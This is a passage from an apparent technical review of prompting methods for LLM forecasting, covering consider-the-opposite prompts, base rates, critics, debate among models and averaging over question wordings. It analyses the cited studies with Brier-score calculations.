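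None of the prompts produced a significant gain, but they may have had benefits too small for the trial to detect reliably. Dividing an estimate by its distance from zero in standard errors gives the standard error, which for the Bayesian prompt is 0.030 / 5.436, or about 0.0055. The other prompts give the same figure. With the multiplier of 2.8 from the earlier power calculation, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was 0.015 or larger. All the estimated gains were smaller than that.

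For pros and cons, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.020 to a loss of 0.002. Even without correction for multiple tests, the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting the 0.01 gain from removing a 10-point bias, and only about a 7% chance of detecting the 0.0025 gain from removing a 5-point bias. Detecting a gain of 0.005 reliably would take about 950 questions with the same models.

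A simpler analysis in the same paper was more favorable, with significant gains after correction for three prompts: the frequency prompt, starting from a base rate, and stating a general principle first. But this analysis treats four models' answers to the same question as independent. If a prompt affected all four models in the same way on each question, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the frequency prompt's gain would fall from 3.3 standard errors to 1.7. The main analysis may also understate the dependence between models' answers, because it doesn't allow a prompt to help every model on some questions and hurt every model on others.

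### Combining the better prompts

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined prompts that had looked promising and tested them on the same 100 questions. They added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

| Combined prompt | Changes in the first study | Change when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis + premortem | −0.007 and −0.008 | +0.004 |
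| Base rate first + step by step | −0.011 and −0.011 | 0.000 |
| Base rate first + frequency | −0.011 and −0.014 | −0.004 |
| Frequency + step by step | −0.014 and −0.011 | −0.008 |
| General principle + scenario analysis | −0.011 and −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Repeat the question + step by step | −0.006 and −0.011 | 0.000 |
| Step by step + deep breath | −0.011 and −0.005 | −0.006 |

Every pair did worse than the better of its two prompts had done alone. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the prompts with the best first results, because luck contributed to those results. The o1 models may also have benefited less from being asked to reason.

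A longer prompt that combined pros and cons, a premortem, scenarios, a base rate and a frequency improved the score by 0.009. Adding the instructions inspired by research on language models reduced the improvement to 0.006, and those instructions alone improved the score by 0.001. Prompts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic generators improved it by 0.004 and 0.003, and a longer superforecaster role improved it by 0.002. Anthropic's tool for improving prompts worsened it by 0.006. None of these changes was significant.

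Prompts from earlier forecasting research did no better. A prompt to give reasons for no, then reasons for yes, then check for overconfidence scored 0.004 worse. Halawi and colleagues' similar prompt scored 0.003 worse, and one that requires a probability, with a base rate as the fallback, scored 0.006 worse. The only significant result was a loss of 0.023 for a prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, that requests odds conditional on several related statements.

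Averages across models may hide large differences between them. Halawi and colleagues gave models 914 questions without news articles and compared their direct answers with their answers to a prompt that made them write out their reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.238 | 0.238 |
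| Gemini Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |

The effect ranged from a gain of 0.013 for Gemini Pro to a loss of 0.042 for Llama 2. Without news or additional training, the full system's elaborate prompts brought GPT-4 Turbo only from 0.208 to 0.206. Some of that small improvement may have come from averaging, since the system combines several forecasts.

### Whether models revise their first view

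Asking a model for counter-arguments may fail because the model writes them down and then keeps its original view. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Martingale Score*. They had GPT-4o read other models' reasoning and estimate the probability expressed at each step, then calculated how well the starting probability predicted the later change in probability.

A rational forecaster's starting probability shouldn't predict how the forecast will change after further thought, because someone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident now. The Martingale Score is the slope of a regression of the change on the starting probability, so the ideal score is zero. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.03, a forecast that starts at 80% would rise by 1.8 percentage points more per step than one that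 starts at 20%.

He and colleagues compared three conditions on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket: no special instruction, an instruction to challenge prior beliefs, and an instruction to favor them.

| Model | No instruction | Challenge beliefs | Favor beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
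| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

The instruction to challenge beliefs lowered the average score from 0.031 to 0.018, but most of the drop came from Gemini. The average for the other five models barely changed, from 0.022 to 0.021, and three of the six models had a higher score with the instruction. An instruction to favor prior beliefs raised the score in five models, so instructions could clearly affect the reasoning. But it was easier to strengthen the models' adherence to prior beliefs than to weaken it.

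Conditions with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of about 0.04, the typical Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This is a correlation across models, prompts and ways of reasoning, so it doesn't show that lowering a particular model's Martingale Score would make its forecasts more accurate.

### Asking for a base rate

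A base rate can counteract a one-sided story by giving the model a starting point that doesn't depend on the story. Six of the prompts in the 38-prompt trial asked for base rates, comparable cases or updates from a prior probability, or supplied example forecasts. The control's average forecast was 45.3%.

| Prompt | Added instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
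| Frequency | Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would have this outcome | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Multiple reference classes | Estimate rates for several groups of similar events and weigh them | 44.3% | −0.004 |
| Analogy | Consider how a similar past event unfolded | 45.8% | −0.002 |
| Examples | Read three sample forecasts of 65%, 40% and 55% | 47.2% | +0.007 |
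| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | 47.6% | +0.030 |

Ranking these prompts from lowest to highest average forecast also ranks them from best to worst performance. Across the whole trial, the five prompts with the lowest average forecasts all improved the Brier score, and the five with the highest all made it worse.

This looks like the base-rate problem that Pratt and colleagues encountered with PaLM 2. If 35% of the events in the trial happened, subtracting 2.6 points from every control forecast would have improved the Brier score by about 0.005, a third of the frequency prompt's gain. Reversing the wording of half the questions would show how much of the gain comes from a general shift toward No.

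The size of the Bayesian prompt's loss suggests that the prompt made the models worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, because its more extreme forecasts would explain only part of it. Those forecasts were on average 19.9 points from 50%, the largest distance in the trial. For well-calibrated forecasts, multiplying every distance from 50% by *k* raises the Brier score by (*k* − 1)² times the mean squared distance. The Bayesian forecasts were about 1.3 times as spread out as the control's, which would account for a loss of only about 0.004.

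One possible cause is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a model starts at 40% and lists three reasons, each of which doubles the odds. The correct forecast is 84% if the reasons are independent, but only 57% if all three restate one fact. The trial gave the models no new evidence, so they had to find evidence for their updates in the question or their own memory. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

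Prompts often combine a base rate with opposing arguments. The forecasting prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), adapted from a Metaculus template, instructs the model to give the outcome if nothing changes, then one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This reminder lowers the forecast on questions about whether something will change, whatever the scenarios contain. If such a prompt produces better forecasts than a plain one, the improvement may therefore come from the reminder rather than the opposing scenarios.

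### Supplying a base rate

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 15 items in which the scenario states the probability, including the chance that a card is a heart and the chance of admission to a graduate program that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated probability, and the complement gap disappeared.

This shows that the gaps in the main test don't come from an inability to subtract from 100%. But a model can pass the control by copying a number, while real forecasts also depend on details of the case. If an applicant's record is three times as common among successful applicants as among rejected ones, the 25% base rate should rise to 50%. A model that still answered 25% for success and 75% for rejection would be coherent, but its forecast of success would be 25 points too low.

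Giving the model a base rate could still be more useful than asking it for one. In Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns, supplying past frequencies improved coherence, but telling the model to count them didn't. Someone with reliable historical data should therefore put the calculated rate in the prompt and say which cases it covers. Whether this improves the Brier score will depend on how similar those cases are to the one in the question.

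### Warnings about bias

The 38-prompt trial included three warnings. Telling the models to be cautious of overconfidence changed the Brier score by 0.000 and hardly changed the forecasts, whose average distance from 50% went from 13.4 to 13.7 points. A warning against relying on initial values or assumptions reduced that distance to 11.9 points, the lowest in the trial, and raised the Brier score by 0.001. Telling the models not to favor round numbers made the score 0.011 worse.

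Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate the probability of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones, and told the model to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a reported drop of 3.6 points. They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the model's 10-point Skew.

That conclusion depends on which answers changed. Because Skew adds the two probabilities, the same 3.6-point shift could affect it in several ways:

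| Effect of the warning | Change in Skew | Change in P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|
| P(success) falls by 3.6, P(failure) stays the same | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Both fall by 3.6 | −7.2 | 0 |
| P(success) falls by 3.6, P(failure) rises by 3.6 | 0 | −7.2 |

A model that followed the warning would behave as in the last row, where the Skew doesn't change. If the mean covers both kinds of question, it wouldn't change either, so a fall of 3.6 points would suggest that the model had lowered its answers in general. The scenarios have no outcomes, so the test can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

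A warning can also be written for the wrong direction of bias. Suppose it lowers forecasts of good outcomes by 3.6 points. If those forecasts were 6 points too high and otherwise right on average, the Brier score improves by 0.0030. If they were 6 points too low, it gets worse by 0.0056. If the two cases are equally likely, the warning makes the expected score worse. This is a practical concern for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Cho and Koshiyama classify as pessimistic. A warning about overconfidence can likewise make forecasts worse if the model already hedges.

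*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B and found that the prompts' effect varied with the type of bias. On survey-style questions where models tended to choose the first option, the prompts improved a measure of independence from the option's position by 40.5%. On judgment tasks, which included anchoring and neglect of base rates, the prompts reduced accuracy by 4.4%. Accuracy there meant giving the same answer as without the bias trigger, not predicting a real event correctly.

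One explanation is that a model can easily ignore the order of options when told to, but to correct a probability it also has to estimate the size and direction of its own error. A warning can't provide that information unless someone has measured the bias on resolved questions. In that case, ordinary software can subtract the bias more reliably than the model can.

### Tests on 2026 models

Most of these results come from models that did little reasoning unless prompted to. Current models may consider both sides by default, in which case a consider-the-opposite prompt would help less.

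The closest test on recent models is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Six models, from GPT-5.1 to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, read the plans for economic studies and predicted the size of the effects. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the results came out after each model's training cutoff. Vivalt asked the models to consider the literature on a structured group of similar studies in one alternative prompt, and asked for a mixture of scenarios in another. Neither prompt improved accuracy consistently across the models.

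Vivalt also ran the original prompt twice, which shows roughly how much scores change by chance. Between the two runs, the mean squared error fell by 8% for Fable 5, rose by 10% for GPT-5.1, and changed by 3% or less for the other four models. A researcher who ran each prompt only once could easily mistake this chance variation for an effect of the wording.

The study is only partial evidence about consider-the-opposite prompts. The models predicted the size of an effect instead of the probability of a stated event, so they had less opportunity to acquiesce. The original prompt also asked for a range of possible results, which already encourages a model to consider alternatives.

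A direct test would compare two prompts that allow equally long reasoning, one asking for arguments on both sides and the other only for step-by-step reasoning. It would ask each question in both its original and reversed wording, to distinguish better judgment from a general shift toward No.

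## Devil's advocates and debate

A consider-the-opposite prompt asks the model that made the forecast to argue against it. A devil's advocate is a separate call, or a separate role within one call, that argues against the forecast. In a debate, several models read each other's forecasts and revise their own. These methods may supply a reason the first call missed, but they may also move a forecast simply because another model disagreed.

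### What passes between the calls

| Set-up | What passes between calls | Who gives the final number |
|---|---|---|
| One call argues both sides | Nothing | The same call |
| A critic responds, then a model revises the forecast | The forecast and its reasons go to the critic, and objections come back | The original forecaster or a third call |
| Several models exchange forecasts | Each model's forecast and reasons go to the others | Usually software, which takes the median or average of the revised forecasts |

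*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model argue both sides in one call. The model makes the strongest case for a high probability, then argues for a low one and attacks each of its earlier arguments. Because the low side comes last, the reverse order would be worth trying too. Both sides draw on the same knowledge, and in the 38-prompt trial a simulated debate within one call hardly changed the Brier score.

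With a separate critic, it matters which model call gives the final number. In the exam example, the forecaster might answer "70%, because the student attended most classes", and the critic might reply that some topics still feel unfamiliar. If the forecaster then revises its answer, it does so with its own 70% in context. A third call could instead receive the arguments without that number.

In a common debate procedure described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), each model answers the question and explains its reasoning. In every later round, it receives the question and the other models' previous responses, then answers again. The debate ends with one answer per model, and these still need to be combined. Assigning each model a side to defend is risky because debaters tend to become more confident as they argue. In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025),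 debaters' average confidence in winning rose from 72.9% to 83.3%.

### How models revise after advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, receive advice and answer again. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was correct for a city.

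The second prompt described advice from another model and gave that model's accuracy, which varied from 50% to 100%. The experimenters made up the adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The prompt also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it couldn't.

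The last column below compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer, who combines Gemma's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy using Bayes' rule.

| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Visible | 0% | 21 points too high |
| None | Hidden | About 12% | About right |
| Opposing | Visible | 39.2% | 9 points too high |
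| Opposing | Hidden | 85.0% | 30 points too low |

Seeing its own first answer made Gemma more confident, even though the answer gave it no new information. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. In that condition, Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have lowered an ideal observer's. Its response to supporting advice was close to ideal, at 1.1 times the ideal observer's. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. The odds that the model is right should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2.67, which lowers its confidence to 73%. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower it to 61%. When the first answer was visible, opposing advice still had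 2.0 times the ideal influence, after adjusting for the extra confidence Gemma gained from seeing that answer.

When there are two options, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer was. Gemma switched much more readily when that answer was hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is right below this confidence | Gemma switched in most cases below this confidence |
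|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma still usually followed such advice when its own confidence was below 77%.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice. Both are older models, the questions were factual, and the adviser gave no arguments, so current forecasting models may react differently to a critic that explains its objections.

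### How a critic can replace one bias with another

The adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment sometimes agreed with the model, but a devil's advocate always disagrees. Because it objects to correct and incorrect forecasts alike, only the content of its objections can be evidence. A forecaster that reacts to the disagreement itself will make unnecessary changes to good forecasts.

In the exam example, the model gives 70% for passing and 38% for not passing, when the unbiased chances are 60% and 40%. Suppose a critic always argues that the stated event won't happen, and this lowers both forecasts by 10 points, to 60% and 28%. The forecast for passing is now correct, but the forecast for not passing is 12 points too low instead of 2. If the forecasts were otherwise right on average, these errors would add an average of 0.0072 to the Brier score, up from 0.0052.

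In the additive model, the critic changed acquiescence from +4 to −6 points and left the 6 points of desirability bias in place. These two biases cancel when the question is about passing, so someone who asked only that question would think the critic had worked perfectly. A critic that opposes whichever outcome the forecast favors would instead have the same risk of underconfidence as a consider-the-opposite prompt.

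A forecaster that can see its own first answer may keep most of the original bias. Attributing that answer to another model might make it easier to revise, but probably wouldn't stop the forecaster from overreacting to the critic. It may be better to have the critic check the forecast's claims and allow it to report no errors. Its objections would then be evidence against the forecast, provided it objected more often to bad forecasts than to good ones.

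### Searching for bugs before estimating success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a critic on coding tasks, where they could check whether it improved the estimates. AI agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. A second agent built on the same model then read the proposed code and estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could explore the rest of the software but could not run the tests.

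In the standard version, the reviewer simply assessed the code, while the adversarial version required it to look for bugs before giving a probability. The table shows the change from the standard to the adversarial version.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average overestimate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 39 → 26 points | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.31 |
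| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 → 40 points | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.65 → 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 → 20 points | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.36 → 0.26 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but discrimination improved only for Gemini and Claude. Even after the bug search, every Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

The search could have helped by finding evidence about particular pieces of code, or by making the reviewer less confident about all of them. In one case it found real evidence. A standard reviewer gave a short change meant to add a field to search results an 85% chance of working. The adversarial reviewer noticed that another part of the software would still leave the field out and gave the change 25%, and the code did fail.

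To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell for code that worked and code that failed. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working code and 12 for failing code, so the search mostly lowered its confidence whether or not the code worked. Claude's fell by 8 points for working code and 16 for failing code, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops for failing code suggest that the search found useful evidence, but the difference was not statistically significant for either Claude or Gemini.

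The earlier formula for subtracting a constant from every forecast shows that a general fall in confidence could explain most of the improvement in each model's Brier score. Lowering every GPT forecast by 13 points would improve its score by about 0.085, nearly all of the actual gain of 0.09. Lowering Gemini's forecasts by 15 points would account for its whole gain of 0.14. Lowering Claude's by 14 points would account for about 0.076 of its gain of 0.10, so new evidence could explain more of the gain for Claude than for the other two.

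If GPT's standard estimates had stayed the same but 90% of the code had worked, subtracting 13 points would have worsened the Brier score by about 0.06.

Someone who has data on past outcomes can correct general overconfidence without a critic. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT's standard estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into better calibrated ones. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Platt scaling normally keeps forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination.

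The adversarial reviewers also averaged 23.4 steps per task instead of 12.7, so some of the benefit may have come from a longer investigation. A critic of an election forecast has no code to inspect, so unless it can search for news, its objections may do little more than lower confidence.

### Metaculus's search for better prompts

Metaculus tested whether an automated search could find better forecasting prompts. Benjamin Wilson reported the results on Metaculus on June 9, 2025, in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*. The search started from the site's standard prompt, which already asks for opposing scenarios. It generated 25 alternatives, scored them on 112 questions, then altered and combined the best five. After the search had tried 100 prompts, Metaculus tested the best ones on a separate set of 230 questions.

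The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on red and blue teams, in which one side attacks a position and the other defends it. These prompts were long and included other instructions, so the search doesn't show how much the teams contributed. The leading prompt scored 21.5, compared with 15.0 for the standard prompt, although the 90% intervals overlapped. The GPT-4.1 prompts also improved the scores of GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with them than with the standard prompt. A separate search for DeepSeek-R1 found no improvement.

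The questions were still open, so Wilson scored the prompts against the Metaculus community's forecasts instead of outcomes. With *c* for the community forecast and *p* for the model's, the score was:

100 × [*c*(log₂ *p* + 1) + (1 − *c*)(log₂(1 − *p*) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and matching the community gives the highest possible score, which averaged 38.8 on the test questions. This measure penalizes a model for being more accurate than the community. If the community forecasts 70%, a model that also forecasts 70% scores 11.9 and one that forecasts 90% scores −10.3, even if 90% is the true chance.

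The advantage did not last when the forecasts were scored against outcomes. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, on about 350 questions in the live tournament of fall 2025, the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, while the baseline averaged 4.71. Possible reasons are that the community forecasts were outdated and that the search ran each prompt once, while Metaculus's bots normally combine five forecasts.

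Other tournament evidence is also discouraging. One prizewinner in fall 2025 called using several personas a mistake and said the final-stage model was bad at real criticism. Two small tests by Metaculus found little or no benefit from combining personas. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, a survey of the spring 2026 tournament, found a correlation of −0.07 between using self-critique or red teams and a bot's score. With only 41 bots, the 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to +0.24, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Bots that used self-critique may also have differed from the others in many ways.

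### Deliberation among models

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm tested whether exchanging forecasts makes a group more accurate. They ran groups of three models on 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one of them. Each model first forecast alone, then received the other two forecasts with their reasoning and could revise its own. The group's forecast was the median, both before and after the exchange.

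In half of the conditions, all three models received the same background information. In the others, each received a different part of it.

| Group and information | Brier score before | Brier score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Different models, different information | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
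| Copies of one model, different information | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

The improvement in mixed groups was in addition to any benefit from taking the median of three independent forecasts. A second attempt doesn't seem to explain it, because the copies had one too. When all the models had the same information, the changes in mixed groups and among copies differed by about 2.8 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. This difference is stronger evidence that diversity matters than the fact that only one of the four changes was significant.

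The improvement is less certain. Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for testing four conditions, and multiplying the smallest p-value by four gives 0.056. The calibration curves showed no consistent change. Among copies with the same information, the Gemini groups accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the worsening in log loss, a score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Copies of GPT-5 and Sonnet hardly changed, so exchanging forecasts with copies may be useless for some models and harmful for others.

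It is also unclear why the mixed groups improved. Schneider and Schramm expected models to benefit from sharing facts, but the background information didn't significantly improve even the independent forecasts. The models may have benefited from each other's reasoning instead, but the study didn't test this separately.

Copies of a model may sometimes forecast more accurately together than independently. *FutureSim* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek V3.2 agents did slightly better when they ran together. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, and the advantage seemed to be there from the start, so it may not have come from deliberation.

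### Giving each model different evidence

Copies of one model have more information to exchange if they receive different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini on 375 Polymarket questions. They gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents for each question and divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast, received the others' forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again.

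The system had a Brier score of 0.178, which was 12% to 18% better than the strongest single-agent and multi-agent alternatives. Most of the advantage disappeared when every copy received the same documents or when the copies didn't share their reasoning.

Li, Tao and colleagues argue that sharing only numerical forecasts can't add information about the outcome. This seems too strong when the copies of the model have different documents, because a forecast of 90% suggests that the copy that made it has read favorable evidence. Sharing the reasoning is still more useful, since the other copies can then judge whether that evidence deserves so much weight.

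These results don't necessarily conflict with Schneider and Schramm's. Dividing the background information can help only if the information is useful, and in their study it didn't seem to be. The two studies also used different models and questions.

A multi-agent system may appear better than a single model just because it has more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to rule this out by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template in five set-ups, without web search. On 100 Polymarket questions, no difference between any two set-ups was significant after correction for multiple tests. A sample this small could easily miss a gain the size of the one in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups.

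Exchanging documents and arguments also doesn't directly correct a bias that the question's wording causes in every model. If acquiescence raises all three forecasts by 5 points, the models may agree on a forecast that is still 5 points too high. Asking one model for the probability that the event won't happen could reveal the bias.

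## Averaging one model's answers over several framings

A question's wording can cause the same error in several models, and also each time one model answers. Averaging repeated answers to the same wording reduces sampling noise, the random variation from run to run, but not this error. Averaging answers to different wordings can remove it if the wordings push the answers in opposite directions.

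### The limit on repeated runs

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) divides the error in an estimate into a random part, which changes each time, and a systematic part, which doesn't. Suppose a model would forecast 55% without bias, but its biases add 12 points to every answer, so single answers vary around 67% with a standard deviation of 7 points. Averaging more runs brings the result closer to 67%, not 55%.

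Errors that differ from question to question can also be similar across runs, for example if the model misjudges the same candidate every time. Suppose each of *n* forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*]

Averaging more forecasts reduces only the second term in the brackets. The table shows the variance of the average as a percentage of the variance of a single forecast.

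| Forecasts averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Averaging two forecasts always achieves half of the possible reduction, averaging four achieves three-quarters, and averaging ten achieves nine-tenths. The possible reduction depends on how correlated the forecasts' errors are. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), which covers infectious disease forecasts, gives an example with 28 equally good models. If their errors were independent, the average would be almost perfect. With moderate correlation, it would improve on a naive forecast by about 50%, and with strong correlation, by between 20% and 30%.

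### What repeated runs have gained

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system in which each run searches for news independently before forecasting. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the median of ten runs scored 0.1138. The type of average hardly mattered, as the mean scored 0.1140 and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts scored 0.1142.

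The single-run score comes from one randomly chosen run per question, so it is noisy too. In a second comparison on the same questions, the single-run score was 0.1199. The two single-run scores differ by more than a third of the gain from taking the median.

The averaging identity gives an estimate of the noise from these scores. If runs on the same question have variance *V*, averaging *n* of them improves the expected Brier score by *V*(1 − 1/*n*). The mean's gain of 0.0042 from ten runs implies that *V* is about 0.0047, a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Even unlimited runs would improve the score by only 0.0047, or 4%. Five runs would achieve 80% of that improvement, which fits the results on another set of 1,610 questions, where the score improved sharply between one and five runs but only modestly between five and fifteen.

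By the same calculation, Yuan and colleagues' 6.6% gain from averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. Anyone can estimate *V* for their own model by running a few dozen questions ten times each, without waiting for outcomes.

Runs of Alur and colleagues' system differ partly because one run finds an important article that another misses. Answers can vary much less when every run receives the same information. In Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time. Averaging the runs therefore reduced its incoherence only modestly, so most of it must have had a cause other than sampling noise.

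*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports similar stability. A model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between runs. The remaining 4% could still matter, because the 96% includes real differences between cases. If all the forecasts together had a standard deviation of 20 points, repeated forecasts for the same response would have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

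Averaging repeated answers can help more with open-ended quantities, where a single answer may be wrong by a factor of ten. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave eight estimation problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that averaging repeated answers from one model reduced its error. The benefit may not be the same size in forecasting, because the study used so few problems and none asked for a probability.

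Running the same prompt repeatedly is unlikely to remove a framing effect. Lim and colleagues found that, for a given task, the kind of wording that produced more bias was usually the same across models. An error that is consistent across models is probably also consistent across runs of one model.

### A balanced set of four wordings

Suppose a hospital appeal succeeds if it raises £50,000 by June 30 and fails otherwise. The unbiased chance of success is 55%. Acquiescence raises the model's answer by 5 points, and desirability shifts it 4 points toward success. The word "succeed" raises the answer by 3 points, and "fail" lowers it by 3.

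| Will the appeal... | Calculation | Model's answer | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeed? | 55 + 5 + 3 + 4 | 67% | 67% |
| not succeed? | 45 + 5 + 3 − 4 | 49% | 51% |
| fail? | 45 + 5 − 3 − 4 | 43% | 57% |
| not fail? | 55 + 5 − 3 + 4 | 61% | 61% |

The average implied chance of success is 59%. Acquiescence cancels out because two questions state success and two state failure. Tone cancels out because each word appears once in a question about success and once in a question about failure. The 4 points from desirability remain, as they did with two questions.

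If forecasts are otherwise right on average, the errors from the first wording add 0.0144 to the Brier score. Picking one of the four wordings at random adds 0.0050 on average, and averaging the forecasts from all four adds 0.0016. The "fail" wording alone would add only 0.0004 because its biases happen to offset each other, but nobody could know this without seeing the outcomes.

The next table shows how much the biases and sampling noise of 7 points per run together add to the Brier score. A single call with the first wording adds 0.0193.

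| Total calls | All with "succeed" | Split equally among the four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0028 |
| 8 | 0.0150 | 0.0022 |
| 40 | 0.0145 | 0.0017 |

Averaging four calls with different wordings reduces framing effects far more than averaging 40 calls with the same wording. It removes as much sampling noise as four repeats would, and it also cancels bias from tone and from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a question as worded.

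The two-question method, which asks about an event and its complement, also cancels acquiescence, but it cancels tone only if a word like "succeed" raises the answer to any question that contains it. The word might instead make success itself seem more likely, which would lower the answer to "Will the appeal not succeed?" Similarly, "fail" would make success seem less likely. Only the second and third implied forecasts would then change, to 57% and 51%.

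| Wordings averaged | The word shifts the answer | The word shifts the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| "succeed" and "not succeed" | 59% | 62% |
| "succeed" and "fail" | 62% | 59% |
| All four | 59% | 59% |

Each pair removes one kind of tone effect and leaves 3 points of the other, while the full set removes both.

The four answers also provide an estimate of acquiescence. In the original example, the answers to the two questions that state success imply an average chance of success of 64%, and the answers to the two that state failure imply 54%. Half the difference is the 5 points of acquiescence. If this estimate were stable across a sample of questions, a forecaster could subtract its average from later forecasts that use only one call. If it varied widely, each new question would still need all four wordings.

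### The crowd within

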